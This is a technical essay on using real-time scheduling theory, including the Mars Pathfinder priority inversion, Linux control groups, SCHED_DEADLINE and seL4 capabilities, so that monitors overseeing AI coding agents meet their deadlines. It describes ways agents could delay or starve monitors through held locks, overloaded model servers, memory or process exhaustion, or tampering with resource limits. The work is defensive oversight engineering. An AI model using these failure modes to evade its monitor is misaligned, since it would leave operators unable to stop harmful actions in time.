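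0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.9

Since 0.9 is below 1, the schedule is safe. The test multiplies the agents' half of the processor by 0.6 because the system drops the agents when it switches to high mode, and it must switch before the virtual deadline of any critical task still running. The high-mode test would still pass with a factor as large as 0.8, so the operator has some choice.

EDF-VD is also close to optimal. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it needs a processor at most a third faster than an ideal scheduler would. Even so, according to Bate and colleagues, the avionics industry mostly uses fixed priorities because it prefers simple schedules and simple analysis. Simplicity is also a good reason for an operator of agents to choose fixed priorities, since somebody may have to work out during an incident why the monitor is late.

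### The dispute over criticality

Safety engineers have several objections to this theory, the first being that its central term, "criticality", has more than one meaning. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, find that researchers use it for at least three things. One is the *safety integrity level*, a grade in safety standards that governs how rigorously engineers must develop a piece of software. The others are the importance of a task, meaning what happens if it is late, and the confidence in its time estimate.

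A task's importance can change without any change in confidence about how long it will take. Graydon and Bate give the example of a military drone that enters a dogfight, where its vision and steering matter more than before and its de-icing matters less. The importance of oversight processes shifts in the same way. The stop command matters most while an agent is deleting files, and the audit log matters most an hour later.

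Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, compared the theory with three safety standards: IEC 61508 for industry in general, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft. In the car standard, an integrity level depends on how severe a failure would be, how likely people are to be exposed to it, and how well they could control it. Two equally severe failures can therefore get the lowest and highest levels if people are much less likely to be exposed to one of them. Dropping the lower-level task would be a mistake if its failure could kill just as many people.

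Their deeper objection is that the theory does not fully isolate critical tasks from less critical ones, because how quickly a critical task finishes depends partly on how the system schedules the others. The standards allow software of different levels to share a processor if engineers can show that the parts do not interfere with each other or that any interference is under control. Esper and colleagues expect that certification authorities would often reject this dependence, and they recommend suspending only tasks with no safety role.

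The use of several time estimates for one task is also disputed. *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (Bletsas, Awan and colleagues, 2018) lists Ernst and Di Natale among the critics who point out that no safety standard foresees this.

Bletsas and colleagues defend the theory by replying that the smaller estimates are thresholds. A critical task that exceeds its threshold triggers a switch, so a threshold that is too low causes needless switches but no missed deadline. If the system cuts off a less critical task at its limit, that limit becomes the task's true worst case, even if it began as a bad guess. This answer seems right, and it suits agents because the operator can choose an agent's budget without predicting anything.

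They accept the criticism about importance and give each task two labels. Criticality determines how carefully engineers must estimate the task's time, and importance determines whether it keeps running after a switch. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records may not need a careful estimate, but stopping it halfway could leave two incomplete copies, so the task would have low criticality and high importance. Their model also allows new tasks to start at the switch, such as a simple rule-based check to replace something the system has dropped. The scheduling equations stay almost the same, with importance determining which tasks belong in which sum.

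Separate labels do not guarantee isolation, because the monitor's deadline still depends on budgets being enforced and the mode switch happening in time. Bletsas and colleagues point to techniques that limit interference through memory and caches, and the deadline depends on those working too. Even so, Bate and colleagues report that avionics companies are adopting AMC and consider its simple bound good enough.

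An operator of coding agents usually doesn't have to convince an aviation authority, so objections about the wording of standards carry less weight, but the engineering behind the standards still applies. Esper and colleagues note that under DO-178C, a monitor must not be vulnerable to the fault it is supposed to detect. A monitor that detects when tasks are starved of processor time therefore cannot depend on the same source of time as those tasks. If it shares an unprotected processor with agents, it fails this requirement, because the overload it should report would also stop it from running.

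The standards also assign a monitor the criticality of whatever it monitors. If an agent could wipe a production database, the process that watches for this needs the same assurance as any other safeguard for that database. The agent can then have a lower criticality, provided the monitor can effectively stop it. Agent work can therefore reasonably count as "less critical" even when agents are dangerous, because the work can wait and the monitor is there to deal with the danger.

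### Slowing less critical work instead of dropping it

Graydon and Bate also object to permanently dropping less critical tasks, as happens in some versions of the theory. Developers told them in confidence that some highly critical functions rely on input from less critical ones and can do without it only temporarily. They argue that a sound design should state when suspended tasks restart.

Later researchers have mostly replaced dropping with reduced service. Liu and colleagues describe three options. The system can lower the priority of less critical tasks, run them less often, or give them less time per run. Lower priority guarantees nothing to a task with a short deadline. Liu and colleagues chose less time per run, an approach that suits programs whose answers improve gradually and are usable early. Their analysis counts the agents' full utilisation up to the virtual deadline and the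 reduced amount afterwards. In the EDF-VD example, the test then becomes

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × U + 0.6 ≤ 1

where U is the agents' utilisation after the switch. It can be as high as 0.25, so the agents could keep five of their ten seconds.

Half a test run is usually worthless to a coding agent, however, so running less often would generally suit agents better. In the fixed-priority example, the agents could still run a full ten-second batch every 40 seconds after a switch. The monitor would finish within 34 seconds, the same as if the system had dropped the agents. The agents would work at half speed but keep the work they had already done.

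Chen, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *Utilization-Based Scheduling of Flexible Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Tasks*, criticise another of the original theory's assumptions, that once one critical task runs long, the system should prepare for all the others to do so. In one of their examples, four critical tasks each use 7.5% of the processor normally and 20% when they run long, while less critical work uses 40%. If all four run long, the total is 120%, so some work must be cut. If only one does, the total is 82.5%. Their scheduler treats each overrun separately and cuts less critical work only as far as necessary, although the exact cut depends on more than these totals.

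On a machine with a separate monitor for each agent, one unusually long transcript would then barely affect the other agents. But several monitors may well overrun at once. For example, if a faulty software update makes every agent print pages of errors, all the monitors have more to process in the same minute. A reserve sized for one overrun at a time would be too small in that case.

### Monitors with no proven worst-case time

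All these calculations require a high estimate of the monitor's running time, and a monitor built on a language model does not come with one. Its running time depends mostly on how much it reads and writes. Past measurements are a weak guide because the agents produce the text it reads. An agent that prints an enormous log, deliberately or not, can make the monitor take longer than it ever has before. Graydon and Bate say that even for conventional software, nobody can generally tell how far the longest time seen in tests falls short of the true worst case.

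One response is to keep language models away from any decision with a tight deadline. Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, studied servers that process data for self-driving cars, where the scheduler has to assign a task as soon as a processor is free. A model call takes seconds, so the scheduler assigns every task by ordinary arithmetic, and the models only adjust its settings, once per 40 tasks. Model replies also have no guaranteed arrival time, so the scheduler always keeps working settings and continues with them if a reply is late.

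In this role, the models gave no benefit under steady load and raised the share of critical tasks finished on time by only half a percentage point during a sudden surge. A blocking monitor differs because the agent's action must wait for the model's verdict. The operator can still use a prepared fallback by deciding beforehand whether to allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed) if the verdict is late.

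*Token caps* can supply the missing estimate. Suppose a monitor reads 4,000 tokens a second and writes 50. An ordinary check reads 16,000 tokens and writes 200, which takes four seconds for each part, or eight in total. If the operator caps the monitor at 32,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, no check can take more than 16 seconds. The worked example uses these two times for the monitor. The ordinary time can be based on measurement, because an error there only causes extra switches. The high estimate comes from an enforced limit, as it does in Vestal's aircraft.

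For this to work, the cap has to cover everything the monitor does in one run. If the program retries a failed check twice, the worst case is 48 seconds and the monitor no longer fits into its 40 seconds. The monitor's reading and writing speeds must also not drop. If agents sharing the model server slow its writing to ten tokens a second, writing the 400 tokens alone takes 40 seconds. The cap limits only the amount of work, so limiting the time also requires reserved capacity on the model server.

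A timeout limits how long the agent waits for a check, but it doesn't add capacity to finish the check. If the server keeps working on a request after it times out, the abandoned check also delays the next one.

An agent that reaches its budget loses some work, which it can usually repeat, but a monitor that reaches its output cap in the middle of its reasoning gives no verdict. Graydon and Bate ask scheduling researchers to explain what happens when an important task exceeds even its high estimate. An operator who caps a monitor's output has to answer that question in advance.

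One answer is to get a rough verdict early and use the remaining time to improve it. Claude Code's two-stage check could work this way, keeping an action blocked if the fast filter flagged it and the slower review ran out of tokens. During an overload, the check would block a larger number of harmless actions, but an unfinished review would never let a flagged action through.

The input cap is harder to deal with, because the monitor doesn't read anything beyond it. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens between two checks, a monitor capped at 32,000 misses 18,000 of them, and the dangerous command may be among those. Reading the rest in the next check helps only if the agent writes less in the meantime. Limiting the agents' output too is more reliable. If together they can add at most 32,000 tokens to the record every 40 seconds, and each check reads only what is new, the monitor can always read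 everything within its 16 seconds.

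## How a low-priority task can block a high-priority monitor

The response-time equations assume that tasks never wait for each other's locks. A *lock* is a marker that only one task can hold at a time, and programmers use it to keep two tasks from changing the same data at once. If a monitor needs a lock that a lower-priority agent holds, the monitor has to wait until the agent releases it. When a high-priority task has to wait for a lower-priority one in this way, it is called *priority inversion*.

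The wait is usually short, because most programs hold a lock only briefly. It can be long if other work interrupts the task holding the lock. Suppose a low-priority task takes a lock, a high-priority task starts waiting for it, and then a medium-priority task becomes ready to run. The medium-priority task doesn't need the lock, but it runs instead of the low-priority task because it has higher priority. The low-priority task can't release the lock until it runs again, so the high-priority task also has to wait for the medium-priority task and any others that arrive in the meantime. In 1997 this sequence caused the computer of a spacecraft on Mars to reset repeatedly.

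### Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and the resets began soon after it started collecting weather data. The best account comes from the engineer who led its flight software team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*

A single processor controlled the spacecraft. It exchanged data with the instruments over a shared connection, or bus, in a cycle that repeated eight times a second. In each cycle of 125 milliseconds:

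1. The hardware started the bus traffic that a scheduling task had set up in the previous cycle.
2. When the traffic ended, a distribution task woke and passed the new data to the tasks that needed it.
3. Later in the cycle, the scheduling task woke, checked that the distribution task had finished, and set up the next cycle's traffic.

The scheduling task had the highest priority of these, and the distribution task ranked just below the task that controlled the landing. The weather task was near the bottom.

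Most tasks read the bus data from a double buffer, a pair of memory areas that lets one task write new data while others read the old. The weather task instead received its data as messages through a pipe, a channel provided by the operating system, VxWorks. To wait for messages, it called the VxWorks function select(), which keeps a list of the channels to wait on. A semaphore, used here as a lock, protects that list.

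The failure happened in four steps:

1. The weather task called select(), which took the semaphore. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it had finished releasing the semaphore.
2. The distribution task woke and tried to write new weather data to the pipe. Writing required the same semaphore, so the task had to wait.
3. More medium-priority tasks ran, and the weather task got no processor time in which to release the semaphore.
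4. The scheduling task woke and found that the distribution task had missed its deadline. It declared an error, and the computer reset.

The reset postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. The scheduling task was in effect a monitor, and it could still run on time because it didn't need the semaphore.

### Corrections to the popular version

Many retellings follow Jones (1997), a message also titled *What really happened on Mars?* It summarises a talk by David Wilner of Wind River, the company that makes VxWorks. Reeves replied eight days later and accepted some of the blame for the errors, because he had described the problem to Wilner without notes.

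| Detail | Popular version | Reeves's account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lock was | In a memory area for sharing data | Inside the select() function |
| Medium-priority work | One communications task | Several tasks |
| What ordered the reset | A watchdog timer | The scheduling task |
| Data already collected | Some lost at each reset | None lost |
| Why the lock lacked protection | Engineers chose to save processor time | JPL overlooked the setting |
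| Debugging tools on board | Left in by luck | Left in by design |
| How JPL sent the fix | As a short program for an onboard interpreter | Through a special patching process |

JPL had protected the semaphores on several other critical data structures, but this lock belonged to a library function, and Wind River had left the protection off by default to make the function faster. The lock's location is the most useful correction for anyone building a monitor, because a team could review every lock in its own code and still miss one in a library.

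JPL initially attributed the problem to overload. In the Associated Press story *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, a spokeswoman compared it to asking a personal computer to do too many things at once. Controllers planned to run activities one after another instead. Load contributed, since the failure required busy medium-priority tasks, but those tasks should not be able to delay a higher-priority one. Spreading out the work made the failure less likely but did not remove its cause.

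### Finding and fixing the fault

The failure occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and its medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. Before launch, the team tested up to the highest data rates it expected, but the actual rates from the surface were higher. The team saw the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and gave priority to the landing software.

After the resets on Mars, the engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in the lab. The flight software included a tool that continuously recorded events such as messages and interrupts. The scheduling task was already programmed to stop the recording and output it when this error occurred. In a 1999 article, *Priority Inversion*, Reeves writes that the team reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and identified the likely fix in under 18 hours.

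The fix was to turn on priority inheritance for the semaphore. This carried some risk because the setting applied to every semaphore that select() created from then on. Wind River's engineers concluded that the slowdown would be minimal and that select() would behave as before, provided only one task waited on any given channel, which was the case on Pathfinder. JPL tested the change extensively before sending it to the spacecraft, and it solved the problem.

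### Priority inheritance and the priority ceiling protocol

The method, called *priority inheritance*, comes from Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky's *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990), so it was already several years old. A task that holds a lock runs at the priority of the highest-priority task waiting for that lock, and returns to its earlier priority when it releases the lock. With this method, Pathfinder's weather task would have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks just long enough to release the semaphore.

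The work a task does while holding a lock is a *critical section*. Sha and colleagues prove that, under priority inheritance, a waiting task can be delayed by at most one critical section per lower-priority task and at most one per lock. If n lower-priority tasks and m locks could cause a delay, the total is at most n or m critical sections, whichever is smaller. With three such tasks and four locks, the delay is at most three critical sections.

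With priority inheritance, delays from waiting for locks can still add up, and tasks can still *deadlock*, or wait for each other forever. For example, an agent may hold lock A and need lock B while a monitor holds B and needs A.

The *priority ceiling protocol*, from the same paper, solves both problems. Each lock has a ceiling, the priority of the highest-priority task that may ever use it. A task can take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. Otherwise it waits, and the task blocking it inherits its priority. Lower-priority tasks can then delay a task by at most the length of one critical section, and deadlock is impossible. However, a task sometimes has to wait even though the lock it needs is free. Roitzsch's *Resource Access Protocols* also describes a simpler variant with the same maximum delay, in which a task doesn't start until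 every lock it will need is free.

To include these delays in a schedule, Sha and colleagues treat them as extra running time. The response-time equation gains a *blocking term*, B, for the longest time that lower-priority tasks can hold a task up:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

In the earlier example, a stop check, agent work and a monitor share a processor, in that order of priority. Suppose the stop check needs two locks, one after the other. The monitor may hold the lock on the list of running agents for three seconds, and the agents may hold the lock on the session records for four.

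With ordinary locks, the monitor might take its lock just before a ten-second batch of agent work interrupts it. A stop check that starts at that moment waits ten seconds for the agents and three for the monitor, then runs for one second. It finishes after 14 seconds and misses its ten-second deadline. With inheritance, the blocking time B is 4 + 3 = 7 seconds, so the check finishes within eight seconds. With the ceiling protocol, B is only the longer of the two critical sections, four seconds, so the check finishes within five.

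Under either protocol, the agents may wait up to three seconds while the monitor runs at the stop check's priority. This raises their longest response time from 12 seconds to 15, which is exactly their deadline. The monitor's own blocking time, B, is zero because no task has a lower priority.

These bounds assume that a task keeps running until it finishes. Sha and colleagues show that if a task pauses n times, lower-priority tasks can delay it by up to n + 1 critical sections, even under the ceiling protocol. A monitor that pauses for three model calls could therefore wait for as many as four critical sections during a single check.

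### What agents and monitors share

Agents and monitors can share many things besides memory on one machine, and most of them are easy to overlook.

| Shared thing | What an agent might do | What the monitor waits for | Work that priority could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lock | Lock session records while it queries a model | Access to mark a session as stopped | The agent's transaction |
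| Tool server that handles one call at a time | Run a long search | A file it needs to check | The search |
| API key with a rate limit | Use up the minute's allowance | The next minute | None |
| Task queue | Fill every worker with long jobs | A free worker | The jobs already running |
| Log writer | Send gigabytes of test output | Confirmation that its verdict is on disk | The log writer |

Short requests can also wait behind long ones in a model server.

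*AgentRM* (2026) classifies the scheduling faults of agent systems, which include urgent tasks stuck behind background work, finished tasks that never release resources, and agents whose heavy use of a rate limit affects others. In their audit, Li and colleagues list an open problem in which safety checks can end up waiting behind long tasks without anyone noticing. They attribute this to agents having no form of priority except emphasis in the prompt, but they did not test it. They also found no locks for coordinating parallel agents, so the locks in the table would mostly belong to the databases and servers that agents use.

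Agents can hold locks for far longer than ordinary programs do. *Position* (2026), which argues for better coordination between agents, points out that database transactions take microseconds, while a model's response takes seconds to minutes. *CoAgent* (2026) concludes that two-phase locking, a standard database method, would make an agent hold its locks for its entire task.

No one has published measurements of how much time monitors lose to locks held by agents, so the following case is an inference from how the parts work. A model server handles one request at a time, and 30 medium-priority coding agents have each just sent it a two-second request.

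| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A low-priority cleanup agent locks the session records and queries the model about which ones to delete. Its request needs four seconds but goes behind the other 30. |
| 5 s | The monitor sees another agent deleting customer files and tries to mark its session as stopped. The records are locked, so it waits. |
| 60 s | The server starts on the cleanup agent's request. |
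| 64 s | The cleanup agent receives its answer and starts deleting old records. |
| 65 s | The cleanup agent releases the lock, and the monitor can finally record the stop order. |

The stop order is 60 seconds late. An agent that runs a command every five seconds could run 12 more in that time. If the coding agents kept sending new requests, the delay would be longer. Giving the monitor its own processor or model server would not help, because it is waiting only for the lock.

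With inheritance, the cleanup agent's request would move to the front of the queue at second 5, and the monitor would get the lock at second 11. But the database manages the lock and the model server orders the requests, so extra software would have to pass the monitor's priority from one to the other. An easier fix is to have the cleanup agent query the model first, check that the records have not changed, and then take the lock only for the one second of deletion. The monitor would then wait at most a second.

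### Where inheritance fails

Raising the holder's priority helps only if the holder is waiting for its turn to run. It makes no difference if the holder is waiting for a ten-minute test run or a person's approval. The monitor still waits for at most one critical section, but the test run makes that section last ten minutes. With a rate limit, there is no holder to speed up, because the agents have already used the allowance.

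Priority inheritance can also help less than expected on an ordinary operating system. *SuperPass* (2026) breaks down the delays that priority inversion causes on mobile devices and finds that lock holders spend most of that time ready to run but waiting for a processor. A holder with a raised priority may still wait behind other work, and several tasks may hold the same lock at once, for example when they are all reading the data it protects. These findings are about phones, whereas an agent that holds a lock during a model call may spend more time waiting for the call than for a processor.

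*The Priority Ceiling Protocol*, lecture notes from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), lists three further requirements for the protocol: a task holds each lock for a limited time, uses only locks from a set known in advance, and releases them all between runs. Agents choose their tools as they go, so nobody can list their locks in advance with much confidence. An operator could assume that any agent might use any lock, but then, while one agent held a lock that the top-ranking monitor also uses, no other agent could take any lock.

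The original protocols also assume a single processor. *Real-time synchronization protocols for multiprocessors* (Rajkumar, Sha and Lehoczky) generalises them to processors that share memory. When the holder runs on a separate machine, the local scheduler cannot raise its priority. If another company runs that machine, the operator probably cannot raise it either.

Finally, the proofs assume that every task eventually releases its locks. An agent that crashes, hangs or gets stuck in a loop may never release them, and B then has no limit. Priority inheritance can make this worse, because a looping agent holding a lock a monitor is waiting for runs at the monitor's priority, ahead of all the other agents.

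Processor-time budgets can cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent takes a lock and then uses up its budget for the period. If the system suspends the agent until the next period, a monitor that needs the lock has to wait too. The system could let the agent continue until it releases the lock, but the operator then has to include the extra time when calculating other tasks' response times, and must still limit that time in case the agent never finishes.

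### Alternatives to waiting

**Sharing nothing** is the most reliable option because it makes B zero. The operator has to pay for a separate database, API key and log writer, and search for hidden dependencies such as the semaphore in select(). Separation can't be complete, because a monitor has to observe agents and a stop order has to reach them.

*Read-only copies* suit monitors and auditors that only need to read. Pathfinder's double buffers worked this way, and the failure involved the one task that received its bus data by another route. But if the system refreshes the copy every ten seconds, the monitor may miss the last ten seconds of activity. That is often acceptable for an after-the-fact monitor but risky for a blocking monitor, because the agent may have changed a file since the last copy. A copy also doesn't help a monitor that needs to write a stop order.

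With a *short timeout*, the monitor stops waiting after, say, two seconds. This limits the delay but doesn't give the monitor the lock. A blocking monitor can then fail closed, but a stop command needs another route, such as cutting the agent's network connection. A time limit on the lock itself also deals with holders that never finish. But a slow agent may continue working after its lock has expired, so the database must reject its late changes, which could otherwise overwrite someone else's.

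*Aborting the holder* means cancelling its work and undoing its changes, so the monitor waits only for the undoing. This can waste a lot of an agent's work. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a single coding session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, and an agent typically can't recover if a model call fails partway through. Cancelling only the database transaction wastes much less work than ending the session, provided the agent can handle the error and try again. *CoAgent* proposes letting the model choose how to repair a conflict, which could save work when the conflict is between agents, but a monitor shouldn't have to depend on an agent's cooperation.

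When a stop order needs a lock, aborting the holder is usually the right choice, even if the holder is an innocent agent, because the agent can generally repeat the cancelled transaction. The exception is a transaction with effects outside the database. If an agent sends a customer a refund notice while it holds the lock, the database can undo the refund but not the message.

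## Reserving processor time and memory on one machine

An operator can divide a Linux machine between a monitor and the agents it watches with *control groups*. A control group is a set of processes that the kernel measures and limits together, and one group can contain others. Processes that an agent starts join the agent's group, so the agent does not get a larger share by launching more programs.

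Suppose a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory runs a monitor and a hundred agents, and the operator caps each agent at two cores and 4 GB. The caps add up to 200 cores and 400 GB, so together the agents can still use the whole machine. The operator should therefore also put all the agents into one parent group and cap the group at, for example, 22 cores and 112 GB, which leaves two cores and 16 GB for the monitor and the operating system. *Control Group v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that nothing inside a parent group can override the group's limits.

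| Setting | What it does | Use |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.weight | Sets a group's share of busy processors | Protects the monitor |
| cpu.max | Limits processor time per period | Caps agents |
| cpuset partition | Gives a group its own cores | Protects the monitor |
| memory.min | Stops the kernel from taking back memory in use | Protects the monitor |
| memory.high | Slows a group that uses more than this | Caps agents |
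| memory.max | Kills processes in a group that cannot stay below this | Caps agents |
| pids.max | Limits the number of processes | Caps agents |
| io.max | Limits disk speed | Caps agents |
| io.latency | Slows other groups when a group's disk requests take too long | Protects the monitor |

These settings are ordinary files, and the agents must not be able to change them. Linux has an option that makes the kernel reject such changes from inside an agent's container. An agent with administrator rights over the whole machine could still undo all the settings.

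### Sharing the processors

A weight is a number from 1 to 10,000, and the default is 100. When the processors are fully busy, each group gets a share of processor time equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all groups with work to do. If the monitor and the hundred agents each have a group at the same level, with default weights, the monitor gets 1/101 of the 24 cores, or about a quarter of a core. If the agents are inside one parent group, they compete with the monitor as one group, and the monitor can have up to half the processor time. Without the parent group, raising the monitor's weight to 10,000 would also give it half, but its share would shrink with every agent the operator added.

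With weights, other groups can use any processor time the monitor leaves. A cpuset partition reserves whole cores that no other group can use, even when the monitor is idle. That takes up a large share of a small machine, but one core out of 24 is a modest share to reserve for a monitor that must respond quickly.

Neither cpu.weight nor cpu.max affects real-time tasks, which Linux runs ahead of ordinary ones. An agent that could give its own processes real-time priority would escape both settings, so the operator has to deny it that permission.

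### When memory runs short

When memory is short, the kernel takes some back from running processes, for example by discarding cached copies of files. It never takes memory that a group is using within its memory.min. A weaker setting, memory.low, protects memory only while the kernel can find some to take elsewhere.

Setting memory.min protects a group's memory only if the groups above it are protected too, because a group's effective protection cannot exceed theirs and the default setting is zero. If an operator sets 4 GB for the monitor but forgets the group that contains it, the monitor has no protection when the whole machine runs short of memory.

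The setting also covers only memory the monitor is already using. If the monitor is using 1 GB, agents may take the other 3 GB, and the monitor has to wait for the kernel to free memory when it needs more. The monitor can avoid this wait by claiming all the memory it will need when it starts. The 112 GB cap on the agents also helps, because it keeps some memory free.

Agents need to be slowed before they reach that cap. If memory.high is set to 104 GB for the parent group, the kernel delays the agents' processes when the group exceeds that level and tries hard to recover memory from them, but does not kill any. Linux kernel documentation warns that a group may still exceed this limit in extreme conditions, and recommends using memory.high where an outside process watches the group and can give it more memory or end the work. If that process is short of memory, the agents may stay slow.

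If the agents reach 112 GB and the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process inside their group and none outside it. By default, this may leave an agent only partly running, with its test run killed and its main program still waiting for the result. Another setting, memory.oom.group, makes the kernel kill all of a group's processes together.

If the whole machine runs out of memory, the kernel may kill any process, including the monitor. The memory.min setting keeps the kernel from reclaiming the monitor's memory, but doesn't stop it from killing the monitor. An operator can prevent that by setting the monitor's oom_score_adj value to −1000. This suits a small, well-tested program, because if an exempt monitor leaked memory, the kernel would kill other processes one after another without stopping the leak.

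Linux also measures memory use imperfectly. It charges a cached file to the group that first loaded it, so a monitor that reads gigabytes of agents' logs may fill its own protected memory with copies of them.

### Processes and disks

A program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up the machine's supply of process numbers before it reaches any memory limit. A monitor that is already running would keep running, but it could not start a new program, such as a command to stop an agent. The operator can prevent this by setting pids.max on the agents' parent group, since separate limits on a hundred agents can add up to more than the machine's supply.

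The io.max setting limits how many bytes or requests per second a group may read from or write to the disk. With io.latency, the operator instead sets a target for how quickly the disk should respond to the monitor. If the disk misses that target, the kernel reduces the number of requests that other groups may have waiting, to one if necessary. The kernel does this only after requests have been late, and only to groups at the same level with a looser target or none.

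Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel can attribute these delayed writes to the right group on only some file systems, including ext4 and XFS. When several groups write to the same file, it also often attributes writes to the wrong group, so agents and monitors should keep separate logs.

All these settings concern speed. An agent that writes slowly can still fill the disk, so an audit log needs its own partition, or the agents need a storage limit.

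### SCHED_DEADLINE and the constant bandwidth server

A weight gives a monitor a share of the processors but no guarantee of when it will run. SCHED_DEADLINE, a Linux scheduling policy, provides both. A task reserves an amount of processor time, its *runtime*, in every period, such as 10 milliseconds in every 100. The scheduler runs the task with the earliest deadline first, and a set of rules called the *constant bandwidth server* limits each task to its reservation.

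The Linux Foundation's *SCHED_DEADLINE* (2016) shows why earliest deadline first needs these rules. In its example, one task uses 5 units of time in every 9, and another uses 2 in every 6. If the first runs for too long, the second misses its deadline. Suppose the first task is an agent, the second is a monitor, and the units are seconds. Both start at second 0, and the agent's first piece of work takes 12 seconds instead of 5.

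| Seconds | Earliest deadline first alone | With the constant bandwidth server |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Monitor's first run | Monitor's first run |
| 2–7 | Agent | Agent, until it has used its five seconds |
| 7–9 | Agent | Monitor's second run, due by second 12 |
| 9–14 | Agent | Agent, with five new seconds and a later deadline |
| 14–16 | Monitor's second run, due by second 12 | Monitor's third run, due by second 18 |

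Without the rules, the monitor finishes its second run four seconds late. With them, it finishes every run on time, but the agent finishes at second 22 instead of 14.

The rules also cover tasks that pause. Suppose the agent runs for one second, waits for a file, and wakes at second 8 with four seconds of runtime left and a deadline at second 9. If it kept that deadline, it could run for four seconds ahead of tasks whose work was more urgent. To prevent this, the scheduler divides the remaining runtime by the time left until the deadline and compares the result with the agent's reserved share. Here 4/1 is more than 5/9, so the agent gets a fresh five seconds of runtime and a new deadline at second 17.

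Linux applies an *admission test*, accepting a reservation of processor time only if the total of all reservations stays below a limit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* gives the default limit as 95% of processor time, or 22.8 cores on a 24-core machine. A monitor that reserves 10 milliseconds in every 100 counts as 0.1 of a core toward that limit. The test prevents the over-commitment that makes separate caps unreliable, but an administrator can switch it off.

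Passing the test guarantees that tasks meet their exact deadlines only if the operator also confines each task to a particular core and sets its deadline equal to its period. Suppose five tasks share four cores. Four of them each need 1 millisecond every 99, and the fifth needs 100 milliseconds every 100, which occupies a whole core. If all five start together, the four short tasks run first, one on each core, because their deadlines are earlier. The fifth then finishes at 101 milliseconds, 1 millisecond late, even though the tasks need only about 1.04 of the four cores. According to the Linux kernel documentation, such delays have an upper bound, and a monitor with seconds to spare can probably ignore them.

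A reservation belongs to a single task, not to a control group, and a deadline task can't start further processes. Coding agents start processes all the time, so the operator would give the reservation to the monitor and leave the agents as ordinary tasks, which run only when no deadline task needs the core. Since the monitor then can't start processes, it should stop an agent by writing directly to the agent's control group instead of launching a separate program.

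### The deadline server

Some operators may prefer to make a monitor a real-time task, which is simpler than calculating a runtime. But a monitor stuck in a loop could then lock out everything else on its core, perhaps including the program an administrator needs to fix it.

Linux used to deal with this by limiting real-time tasks to 950 milliseconds of every second. Bristot de Oliveira (2023) notes in *DL Server* that this limit leaves the processor idle and that many people switch the limit off. Since version 6.12, the kernel has instead had a *deadline server* (Phoronix, *Linux 6.12 Scheduler Code Adds SCHED_DEADLINE Servers & Complete EEVDF*), which reserves time on each core for ordinary tasks to share.

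An early version of the server ran ordinary tasks as soon as they woke, which could delay a well-behaved real-time task even when there was time for both. The final design waits until the last moment at which ordinary tasks can still get their reserved time before the period ends. In Bristot de Oliveira's tests, reported in *SCHED_DEADLINE server infrastructure*, the longest delay to a real-time task was 137 microseconds without the server, about 61 milliseconds with the early version, and 107 microseconds with the final design.

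In another test, a real-time task and an ordinary task each tried to use all of the same core. The real-time task got 94.8%, leaving about 5% for the ordinary one. Bristot de Oliveira lists the server's runtime as 950 milliseconds per second, but the measurements fit a runtime of 50 milliseconds.

All ordinary tasks on a core share this 5%. If a faulty real-time task takes over a core where an ordinary monitor competes with 20 agents of equal weight, the monitor gets about 2.4 milliseconds of processor time per second. A check that needs 50 milliseconds would take about 20 seconds. The deadline server keeps a machine usable for repairs, but the monitor still needs its own reservation.

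The server also does not help every kind of task. The original server did not cover tasks under sched_ext, a system for loading custom schedulers. *Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks* (Righi, 2026) describes a kernel task under sched_ext that could not run for five seconds because a desktop program had real-time priority, and proposes a second server for such tasks. The original server also does not help a real-time task starved by another real-time task.

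The server can also fail. A 2025 patch by Zijlstra, in *sched/deadline*, fixed a fault in which the server got stuck and allowed the starvation it was meant to prevent. Operators who rely on the server should therefore test it on the kernel version they use.

### Processor time as a right in seL4

seL4, a small operating-system kernel designed for high security, lets a program run only if it holds a right to processor time. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, introduced this design. A *capability* is a token that gives its holder the right to use something, and the kernel prevents forgery. Their *scheduling context* is an object with a budget and a period, such as 30 milliseconds in every 100, and a program needs a capability to one in order to run.

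Heiser (2026) points out in *OS Perspective of MCS Safety* that a program without a scheduling context cannot run, whatever its priority. The seL4 Foundation's *MCS Extensions* describes a separate control capability for each core, which lets its holder set budgets and periods. An oversight process could hold this capability and be the only program able to grant processor time to agents. It could then stop an agent by taking away the agent's processor time, without the agent having to read a message or agree to stop.

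The design also separates urgency from criticality. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a drone whose flight control needs two milliseconds of processor time ten times a second. The network driver needs quicker service and so has higher priority, even though losing a packet matters far less than losing control of the drone. If the driver has a budget of 30 milliseconds in every 100, it can interrupt flight control, but flight control still finishes within 32 milliseconds. Similarly, on a machine with agents, an operator could let an interactive agent respond quickly without starving the monitor.

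Like other budgets, a scheduling context's budget does not reserve processor time by itself. The designer of an seL4 system has to check that the budgets of all other threads with equal or higher priority leave the monitor enough time. Linux's admission test does part of this check automatically, but it also prevents operators from promising the same spare time to several less critical tasks.

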